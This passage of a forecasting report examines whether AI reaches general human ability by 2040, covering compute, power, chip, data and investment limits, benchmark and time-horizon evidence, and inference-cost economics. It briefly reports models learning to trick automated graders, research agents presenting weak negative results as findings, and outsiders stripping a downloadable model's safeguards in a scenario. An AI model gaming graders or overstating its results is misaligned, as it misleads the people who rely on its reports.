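Progress would continue after the bend, but in the worst row nine years would bring less progress than a year and a half did at the old pace. These conversions are rough, because a new method can change how much ability a given amount of computing produces. Models without step-by-step reasoning, for example, gained only 6 points a year on the same index. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test compute-based forecasts as rigorously as others test climate models, and the link between computing and ability would be a good first thing to test.

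### Power, chips, data and time

Several physical limits, most visibly electricity, could slow the trend before world output does. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If OpenAI kept tripling its capacity every year, it would need about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030. McKinsey, cited by The Information, projects 156 gigawatts of AI-related demand for data centres that year. OpenAI expects its growth to slow. It forecasts internally that it will have a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12, its capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025.

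A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity that developers will use in 2028 has to be under construction by the end of 2026. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, should have computing capacity equivalent to 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest data centre today. A government can therefore foresee a slowdown in the growth of computing power a year or two ahead by counting the data centres under construction.

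The supply of AI chips is growing fast, but more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The bottlenecks in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. High-bandwidth memory now makes up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in 2026, although cheaper hardware would normally have lowered them.

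For a few years, the leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, they will have about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

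Training data may run short at about the same time. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports Epoch's estimate that the stock of high-quality text is about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and would run out sometime between 2026 and 2032. That period has already begun, but its end is close to the financial slowdown. Under a common rule of thumb, the best amount of training data grows with the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute requires 2.2 times as much data each year, while 1.52-fold growth requires only 1.2 times as much. Developers also have substitutes for existing text. Genewein and colleagues expect that models may learn from data they generate themselves by acting in simulations and in the real world. This works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, and there is less reason to expect it to work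 for legal judgement or care for the sick.

Longer training runs have been a cheap way to get more computing out of the same chips. Epoch AI finds that their duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but sees little economic sense in runs longer than about nine months, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish with a better model. On current trends, the leading developers reach nine months around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4), unless developers bought more chips to run at once, which would raise the upfront cost of a run.

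### Whether revenue can pay for the investment

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so money was not the limit, at least in that case.

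Nevertheless, the companies' operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover these sums. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) adds Oracle to the four. From January to September the five invested $556.9 billion, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion. A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over after investing. Epoch AI had projected that investment would overtake operating cash at about that time, with investment growing 70 percent a year and operating cash only 23 percent. The companies remain profitable because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over its life, but they have to fund further growth in investment from savings, borrowing or new shares. The rating agency S&P forecasts that six large companies will have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and recover only by 2029 (cited in 王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*).

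Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. The chip designer Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of it, and Google backs part of the rest. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5 percent on a smaller, unguaranteed part with lower priority for repayment. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. That seems right for 2027, but the guarantees only move the risk to Broadcom and Google, and borrowers still need enough AI revenue to repay the loans.

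If AI investment levelled off at $1 trillion a year, annual depreciation of equipment would eventually reach about $1 trillion too, and revenue would have to cover that plus electricity, staff and interest. Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $47 billion in May 2026 and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February, for a total of about $72 billion. Their combined revenue would reach $1 trillion in about two and a half years if it tripled each year, or six and a half years if it grew by half each year. Cloud companies also earn money from AI in other ways, such as better-targeted advertising, so the two developers would not have to earn the full amount themselves.

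Forecasts of investment differ most for the years after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts expecting $777 billion for 2026, about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and almost no growth from then to 2030. The research firm TrendForce, counting nine companies including four Chinese ones, expects $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The forecast of almost no growth after 2027 is somewhat doubtful, because the companies raised their own plans for 2026 by at least $80 billion, from about $640 billion at the start of the year.

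The stock of chips would keep growing for a while even if spending levelled off. Suppose chips last five years and yearly spending stops growing after a period of 70 percent annual growth. Four years later, companies would own chips worth 2.2 times as much as when growth stopped, and the newer chips would also be better. Leading developers can also take a larger share of the chips, so it could be several years after investment stops growing before AI progress visibly slows.

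### What an early bend means for the three paths

The compute available in 2040 depends heavily on when the bend comes, because growth then slows from fivefold to 1.52-fold a year. If the bend comes a year earlier, the largest run in 2040 is about 3.3 times smaller. If it comes in 2028 instead of 2031, that run is about 36 times smaller.

If growth in training slows early, and general ability needs much more training than developers can afford by then, AI follows the limited path. Developers may also reach general ability by letting models work longer on each task, in which case the shortage would be of chips to run models rather than to train them. Chips would be scarce just when every employer wanted them, leading to the expensive path. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen five- to tenfold a year, which makes this outcome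 less likely.

Better algorithms could keep AI progress fast even if growth in computing power slows early. If algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold a year without depending on more hardware, effective compute would still grow about fifteenfold a year after the slowdown, the same rate as calculated for the years before it. If algorithmic gains depend mostly on growing hardware, they will slow along with it. The explosive scenario requires AI researchers who can keep finding improvements while the stock of chips grows only slowly.

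## The limited path: AI stays short of general human ability

More computing power leads to AGI only if the methods that use it can produce general human ability. On the limited path, they have not done so by 2040. AI may outperform every human at programming or mathematics, but it fails at enough other cognitive work that employers still need people for most of it.

People expect such a future for different reasons, and each reason requires something different of the next 14 years.

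| Version | What must stay true until 2040 |
|---|---|
| Limit of principle | No machine that people design, and no machine that such a machine designs, can match human thinking |
| Limit of present methods | Today's methods fall short however much computing power they get, and neither people nor AI find better ones in time |
| Slow adoption | AI may become as capable as people, but products, habits and rules change too slowly for it to do most of their work |

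Strictly speaking, slow adoption is different from the limited path, because a laboratory could have AGI in 2032 while most offices carry on as before. But a labour ministry would see much the same economy for years under either one, and people often confuse the two.

The argument that the limits of present methods will keep AI short of general human ability depends heavily on nobody finding the missing idea before 2040. If the chance of finding it were 5 percent each year, an invented figure, the odds of reaching 2040 without it would be slightly worse than even. A sceptic can therefore be right about the limits of today's systems but wrong to expect that AI will still fall short in 2040.

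### Takahashi's upper bound

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) describes its upper-bound outcome, a limit in principle on machine intelligence, in two ways. In the abstract, the cognitive abilities of human-designed systems and their descendants stay below the human level. In the body, the limit stops machines from ever operating without human instructions. A system that could solve any problem people gave it, but never started work unasked, would fit the second description but not the first.

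Takahashi finds no physical law that would keep AI short of general human ability. If human thinking consists of what the brain computes, a machine that carries out the same computation has the same abilities. Energy does not rule out such a machine either. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10^-15 joules per calculation. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. A calculation that erased 100 bits could therefore, in theory, use less than a three-thousandth of the energy the brain uses per calculation.

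He does leave open whether anyone can develop such a machine at a realistic cost. Engineers who cannot design a human-level system directly might still design one that improves its own structure. How hard that is depends on whether intelligence divides into modules. If there are ten modules with ten possible designs each, searching through complete systems means considering ten billion combinations, while improving each module separately means considering only a hundred designs. The idea that human-level intelligence divides this way is untested.

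The upper bound holds only if both routes stay closed permanently. The version about autonomy has become less convincing since the paper first appeared in Japanese in 2018. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents (systems that carry out a task through many actions of their own) had built an operating system for $916.92 in fees, with no human corrections during the final run. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined the claim with colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They object that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that Google released neither the code nor the logs. They still count the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Agents still need instructions from people, but they can now do a great deal of work from a single set.

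### Unfamiliar problems and learning from experience

Most sceptics make the more modest claim that present methods will fall short. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence by producing one token after another. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his argument, they lack an internal model of the world, sensory grounding and the ability to plan. He proposes a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which would learn abstract representations by observing the world.

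In October 2024 LeCun wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", but could take much longer. His central guess therefore falls before 2040, and only the possibility of a much longer wait supports the limited path. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more pessimistic. He doubts both today's designs and how far deep learning, the general method behind them, can go. Sarma and colleagues cite his 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which is older than every system in use today.

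LeCun and Marcus both doubt that these systems can handle problems unlike those in their training data, and some evidence from older models supports them. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 completed more tasks and did better work than those without it when the tasks were within the model's range, but they did substantially worse when the tasks were outside it. Emily Bender and colleagues used the phrase "stochastic parrots" to express a related fear, that fluent text hides a lack of understanding.

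Test scores have not plateaued since then. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, OpenAI's o1 scored about 8 percent and Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 37 percent. Epoch AI's index of general capability has kept rising at about the same rate since September 2024. This counts against the claim that present methods have stopped producing gains. It is weaker evidence about performance on unfamiliar problems, because test questions sometimes leak into training data and developers optimise for well-known tests. Leading tests often stop being useful within two years because nearly every new model gets close to full marks.

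*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out near-term expectations that sceptics and others who disagree about AI can share: existing benchmarks will probably saturate by 2028, but AI will keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. These failures will come from "long-tail errors", mistakes in rare cases that together come up often. A perfect score on any single test would therefore do little to settle the disagreement.

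Sarma and colleagues propose a better test, which is whether training runs costing $10 billion or more bring robust gains on unfamiliar tasks, in causal reasoning and over long projects. If costs keep growing at their recent rate, developers will pass $10 billion per run in 2027 or 2028. If performance on such tasks stayed brittle at that scale, it would be real evidence that present methods have a limit.

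LeCun's objection concerns what a model knows when training ends. Another objection is that models don't learn on the job afterwards. A person who has done a job for a year knows which customers complain and which forms get sent back. A language model's internal numbers normally stay fixed while people use it, so it starts each job with the same training, plus whatever notes somebody gives it. Even people who expect AI to spread quickly through the economy say that existing systems cannot learn on the job, though they expect future ones to.

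Kapoor and Narayanan use self-driving cars as an example of how safety slows AI development. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving them further, but the process took over two decades because safety limited how quickly each round could grow. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It argues that cars took so long because AI learns inefficiently from data, and that nothing suggests its efficiency must stop at or below the human level.

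Teenagers can learn from few examples, which is strong evidence against the claim that such learning is impossible in principle. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that present methods cannot achieve it. Engineers have known for decades that people learn this way, but they have not been able to work out from that how to build a machine that does.

### Errors over long tasks

Small chances of error add up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 0.95 per step, it is about 0.6 percent. Calculations like these were once a strong argument that agents would never manage long projects.

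Under the same formula, the problem can shrink quickly as reliability improves. If each step has a 0.999 chance of success, the system completes 100 steps 90 percent of the time, and its chance of success falls to half only after about 690 steps, compared with 69 at 0.99. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the system handle tasks about ten times as long. An agent that makes just as many mistakes but repairs nine out of ten gets nearly the same benefit. This is one way steady improvement can look like a sudden jump to someone who only counts finished tasks.

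METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, directly measures the length of tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and that the trend may be accelerating. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that compounding errors set a fixed limit on task length.

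But most jobs require success more than half the time. Suppose a system has a 50 percent horizon of eight hours and the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work. The following table shows how long a task it can do at higher success rates, and how long each of those horizons would take to reach eight hours if it doubled every seven months.

| Success rate required | Longest task | Time to reach eight hours |
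|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 8 hours | Already there |
| 80 percent | 2.6 hours | 11 months |
| 95 percent | 36 minutes | 26 months |
| 99 percent | 7 minutes | 43 months |

An AI system reported to handle eight-hour tasks would handle only seven-minute tasks for an employer who needs 99 percent reliability. If the trend holds, systems would reach eight hours at that reliability in less than four years, so the need for reliability alone would not keep AI on the limited path until 2040. The real gap could be wider, because some faults persist even as a system improves in other ways. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others which proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, since reliability has lagged behind.

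No set of tasks can reliably measure a time horizon much longer than its longest tasks, so the figures become less informative at the long horizons that are of most interest. Results also depend on the scaffold (or harness), the software around a model that gives it memory and tools. A poor scaffold can hide an ability, and one tuned to a particular test can exaggerate it. Kapoor and Narayanan raise this doubt about Google's operating system. Anyone comparing two scores should check that the scaffold was the same.

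If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, agents could do week-long subprojects by the late 2020s. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year would take another five or six doublings, or a little over three years. The limited path is therefore plausible only if the trend breaks by about the early 2030s, or if task length turns out to measure something narrower than general ability.

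### Work that no program can grade

That narrower reading is plausible, because a time horizon can only be measured on tasks that somebody can score. Training also works best where a program can check the result, and no program can check whether a research question was worth asking.

In the plateau scenario by Özcan and colleagues, problems with automatic grading hold agents back. Every field needs its own grader, models learn to trick the graders instead of mastering the work, and graders written by AI are often the easiest to trick.

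*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of such work. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and further credits for chips. The researchers behind the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They could judge in detail whether the agent had made progress, and it could not look up their answer because their paper was unpublished.

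The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those of the human authors, so a shortage of ideas explains little of the failure. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. In both cases, they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. AI reviewers found faults in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

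Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they read and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had six days for questions on which the human authors had spent months, but the agents finished early and spent less than half of their model budget. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that company's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so a bad scaffold is an unlikely explanation. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of Kirgis's co-authors, are known for expecting slower change, so it matters that the team released the material for the paper that is now public and others can judge it.

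Other experiments seem to show the opposite, but they rely on peer review. That is weaker evidence of research ability than expert grading of a known question, even with only two graded cases. One of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025, and a system called Zochi had a paper accepted at a major language conference, with some human help. But when NeurIPS ran its review process twice on the same submissions, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

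The result supports a version of Sarma and colleagues' limit of present methods that would be especially hard to overcome. Today's systems may lack both general ability and the ability to invent the designs that would provide it. If so, people will have to make the breakthrough, at human speed. It is too early to rely on this. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, and if the original authors begin to accept the results, this form of the argument will lose most of its support.

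### Why capable AI might change little

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to AI as Normal Technology states that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities advance rapidly. They do not predict that AI will stop advancing, so they think disappointment with a new model is no reason to agree with them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the route to these effects into methods (such as language models), products (an AI code editor), early adoption (individuals making simple apps) and adaptation (software tailored to each person). Adaptation can be very slow. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of leaving it unchanged is enormous.

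They also believe that AI has little room to exceed human ability in some fields. Unlike chess, election forecasting does not benefit from enormous amounts of calculation, so they expect trained teams with simple tools to forecast nearly as well as the available data allows. The argument about slow adoption does not depend on this claim, which covers only a few tasks.

People can have access to AI and still use it little. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason step by step, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users turned to them on any given day. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are old, and they reflect adoption more than AI's current ability.

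The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, but the boldest users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The two surveys evidently defined use differently, so planners should be careful with either number.

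The reply is more convincing for AI companies than for hospitals. These companies face little regulation, know the tools well and adopt them at once. If AI sped up their research enough, its abilities could advance rapidly inside a few companies while hospitals changed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles outside the technology would still limit its effects, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

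So far, even large gains in output are weak evidence of gains in final products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Suppose that writing code takes 40 percent of the work on a product and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else stays the same. Each product then takes 65 percent of the former time, so the company finishes only about 1.5 times as many, provided the extra code is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor add that in law and science, competitors may use faster tools mainly to outdo one another, with little benefit to anyone else.

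Self-reports can be wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its size. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Today's tools are better, so the slowdown may no longer hold. Across whole economies, research on Denmark found that AI had minimal effects up to early 2024, and in May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson pointed to American growth that was still average and unemployment still below 5 percent. None of this shows that adoption will stay slow, since the gains from electricity also took a long time to appear.

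### What the evidence leaves standing

The weakest case for the limited path is that AI cannot reach general human ability even in principle. No physical argument has ever supported this claim, and agents that work for days have made a fundamental barrier to autonomy less plausible. Some people may still hold the view on philosophical grounds, but governments should not base their budgets on it.

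The simplest argument for a limit to present methods was that language models were about to stop improving, and it no longer holds. In the plateau scenario that Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025, a shortage of data and an "investment drought" stop companies from training ever larger models by late 2026. The largest American cloud companies were still increasing their investment rapidly in the third quarter of 2026. The scenario's date was wrong, but the same constraints could still take effect later, when spending can no longer grow so fast. The argument remains plausible for judgement, which means choosing what to work on, knowing when a result is good enough and starting again when it is not.

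The argument that adoption will be slow has held up best. Better models do not refute it, and the evidence from the wider economy is consistent with it. A weakness of the argument is that almost any laboratory result is compatible with it, so only years of economic data can show it to be wrong.

### What 2040 looks like

The plateau scenario runs only to 2029. In one of its endings, a company trains a model with five times the computing power of any public predecessor, gains little from it, and AI shares collapse. Useful tools still spread, many of them small enough to run on a phone. If the scenario continued to 2040, the economy would have grown at about its historical rate, or somewhat faster if the tools helped. Accountants would leave routine reconciliation to software and spend their time on records that contradict each other. Scientists would run many more experiments than they do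 now but still decide which results to believe. Firms may have trouble training people for these jobs, because AI is best at the routine work that beginners once learned from.

Public finances would be much like today's, because income tax would still come largely from wages. Grid operators and others who had built for faster growth would lose money.

Such a world could still be dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. In the plateau scenario's other ending, the expensive training run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a comparable model that anyone can download. By December 2027, outsiders have removed its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments. The EU responds by giving its cybersecurity agency emergency powers.

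Employment figures in 2040 could look much the same whether AI is still limited or a few laboratories run systems that can do most cognitive work but adoption has been slow. A labour ministry that watched only those figures could not tell which was true. It might design a retraining programme to last 20 years when employers would need a very different workforce in five.

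## The expensive path: general ability that costs too much for most uses

On the expensive path, AI could do most cognitive work in 2040, but people still do it because people are cheaper or because there is too little AI to meet demand. Nobody can observe this path yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had given six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The available evidence shows only what lesser abilities cost when they first appeared and how quickly they became cheap.

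### When a capable system costs more than a person

An employer compares a person's pay with the cost of a finished task:

cost per success = (running cost + checking cost per attempt) ÷ success rate

Suppose a person does a job for $120. An AI attempt costs $30 to run and $40 to check, and half of the attempts succeed. Each success then costs $140, so the employer keeps the person. A success would cost $87.50 if 80 percent of attempts succeeded, or $80 if computing were free and the success rate stayed at 50 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how little the AI system has to improve to become cheaper than the person. Even at a 50 percent success rate, it is cheaper once an attempt costs less than $20 to run.

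Cheap computing can't make AI less expensive than a person if the checking cost divided by the success rate is already more than the person costs. With $40 checks, that happens when fewer than one attempt in three succeeds, and a system that unreliable hardly has general ability. At 80 percent success, a check would have to cost at least $96, nearly as much as paying a person to do the job. Checks can cost that much when, for instance, an engineer must redo a calculation before signing it. But employers also check people's work, and other AI systems could take over some of the checking. So for most jobs, this path will last until 2040 only if the running cost stays high.

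Missed failures add to the cost because somebody has to pay for the consequences. If half of all attempts fail and the checker misses one failure in ten, about 9 percent of the accepted work is wrong.

Longer reasoning makes each attempt more expensive, but it can make a success cheaper. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent given only a plain description of a software fault fixed it 47 percent of the time with little reasoning and 99 percent with a lot. If each attempt cost $5 to run with little reasoning or $20 with a lot, plus $40 to check (invented figures), a success would cost $96 with little reasoning and $61 with a lot. Better instructions also raised the success rate, which was 99.6 percent across ten descriptions that were more structured. Extra reasoning made little difference on most of the experiment's five tasks because they were easy.

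Repeated attempts become very expensive on long tasks. *Agent economics*, a rough model from an online forum, combines running costs with the assumption that an agent has a fixed "half-life", meaning that its chance of success halves each time the task grows by a set number of hours. The cost of a success therefore rises exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost of a person's work rises only in proportion to it. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would complete about 3 percent of 40-hour tasks, so it would need 32 attempts on average to finish a week's work. If each attempt costs $1 to run and $12 to check per hour of task length, and a person costs $120 an hour, this agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about 26 hours. Free computing would raise that limit to only 27 hours, but doubling the agent's half-life to 16 hours would raise it to 51.

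Checking the work in parts also greatly reduces the cost. If someone can check the 40-hour task in five eight-hour parts, each part takes two attempts on average, and the whole task costs $1,040 instead of $16,640. The exponential cost is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for work that nobody can judge until the end, such as a long negotiation.

### High cost and rationed supply

If every task takes an enormous amount of computing, anyone can buy the work, but few tasks are worth the money. If each task takes little computing but there are too few chips, the supplier has to ration the work. It could profitably charge less than a human wage, but it has more customers than it can serve. It can raise the price until enough of them drop out, or keep the price low and limit access through waiting lists, usage limits or long contracts.

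Suppose a system costs $20 an hour to run and replaces work that costs $120 an hour. If there are enough chips for one million copies but employers want ten million, the price could rise close to $120. The technology would look expensive to customers, but a competition authority could see from the supplier's profit of nearly $100 an hour that the price was far above the running cost. Subsidizing schools' use would make more uses worthwhile if the supplier could add capacity, but if the number of chips were fixed, it would mostly raise the price and take access away from other users.

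According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, computing power will soon run short if current trends continue, particularly for agents that work with a lot of text at once. Access to the best systems would become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller models. These users would not necessarily lose anything, because Epoch AI expects the smaller models to match today's best ones quickly.

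Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. If agents with general ability needed a hundred times as much computing as those on leading models, the same hardware would run only 330,000 to 1.7 million of them. That would be enough for research laboratories and the largest banks, but not for most offices.

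Such a shortage would not last long if capacity kept growing at its current pace. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate would grow a hundredfold in three years. Once investment stops rising, growth might eventually slow to about 1.5-fold a year, driven by better chips, and a hundredfold increase would then take 11 years. Rationing is therefore most likely to last if general ability arrives after the investment boom has ended.

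### What the same ability costs over time

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper vary widely, partly because they measure different prices. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* tracks the price per token of models that reach a given score on one of six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so it is less clear that they will continue.

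Newer models often use more tokens, so a lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They find that the cost of a fixed score fell about 5-fold a year on science questions and about 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for programming is also about 5-fold, but it rests on 13 observations, and its 90 percent interval includes a rise in cost. High scores became cheaper much faster than low ones, with costs falling 31-fold a year for the highest group of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

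In September 2026 Epoch AI published a more detailed study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes how they tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of answering a science question fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in less than 18 months. The decline slows over time, from an average of 66 percent a quarter when models first reach a score to 32 percent a quarter two years later, which is still nearly fivefold a year.

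These results apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model, and developers may have trained some models specifically for the tests. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) looks at the market as a whole. It uses archived list prices and benchmark scores to estimate how price varies with ability each month, and then tracks the price of the same ability over time. That price fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 59 percent. The list prices of individual models fell by only about 7 percent a year. Nearly all of the gain came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price, so a company that kept using an old model missed most of it.

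Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. Three versions of his index differ on whether it rose or fell, and all are compatible with no change. He had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to every earlier month. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they don't contradict that study. In the revised paper, Zhu withdrew the per-task result from an earlier version.

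The best available ability gets more expensive even as the price of a given ability falls. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their example, prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, so the best result costs ten times as much as before. Only a handful of models per benchmark set records in their data, so the exact rates are uncertain.

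ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation, gives an extreme example of both trends. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on them at a high setting. A less expensive version scored about 75 percent for about $200 per task. *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year* (Ghauri, 2025), a short personal essay based on the foundation's leaderboard, reports that GPT-5.1 reached that score a year later for $0.67 per task. A 300-fold fall in cost on one well-known test is weak evidence about the cost of office work, where there is no answer key and checking the results costs money.

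### The dispute over inference costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. He used a METR chart that shows how agents' 50 percent time horizons grow with spending. On that chart, human programmers cost at least $120 an hour. Each agent cost less at its cheapest point, from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3.

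But costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what an agent could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The o3 model cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its full time horizon. Each attempt at such a task therefore cost $525, and because half the attempts failed, each success cost $1,050 before checking, while a person would have charged $180.

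Ord considers this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially. If so, practical use will lag increasingly far behind METR's trend. He notes that the chart includes few models and that METR's prices for OpenAI's models may have been estimates several times too high, so he puts little weight on the direct comparison with human wages. In related work, he argues that recent training methods help mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, these longer outputs add to the cost of every use.

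Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes that the costs last. Every model in Ord's comparison was among the best when it came out, so the comparison cannot show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year overall. At the faster rate, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

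Epoch AI concedes that this could slow down. Models below some size may be unable to act as capable general agents, however developers train them. Small models that learned from larger ones also tend to be more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord is mostly describing what a new ability costs when it first appears, and Epoch AI is describing what it costs a few years later. A forecast that uses METR's trend to predict when AI will do tasks that take a person a month should therefore add some time for the price to fall. Anyone who expects those tasks to stay expensive for a decade needs a reason to think their price will fall more slowly than it did for earlier abilities.

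### Whether high costs could last until 2040

The main objection to the expensive path is that frontier AI capabilities become cheap within a few years. If the first general system costs a hundred times as much as a person for the same work, and checking its work adds little to that, the number of years depends on how fast the system's price falls.

| Yearly fall in the cost of the same ability | Basis for the rate | Years until AI costs no more than a person |
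|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's study of the cheapest model at each score | 1.8 |
| 5-fold | Low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues give | 2.9 |
| 1.7-fold | Zhu's price per token, adjusted for ability | 9 |
| 1.5-fold | Better chips alone | 11 |

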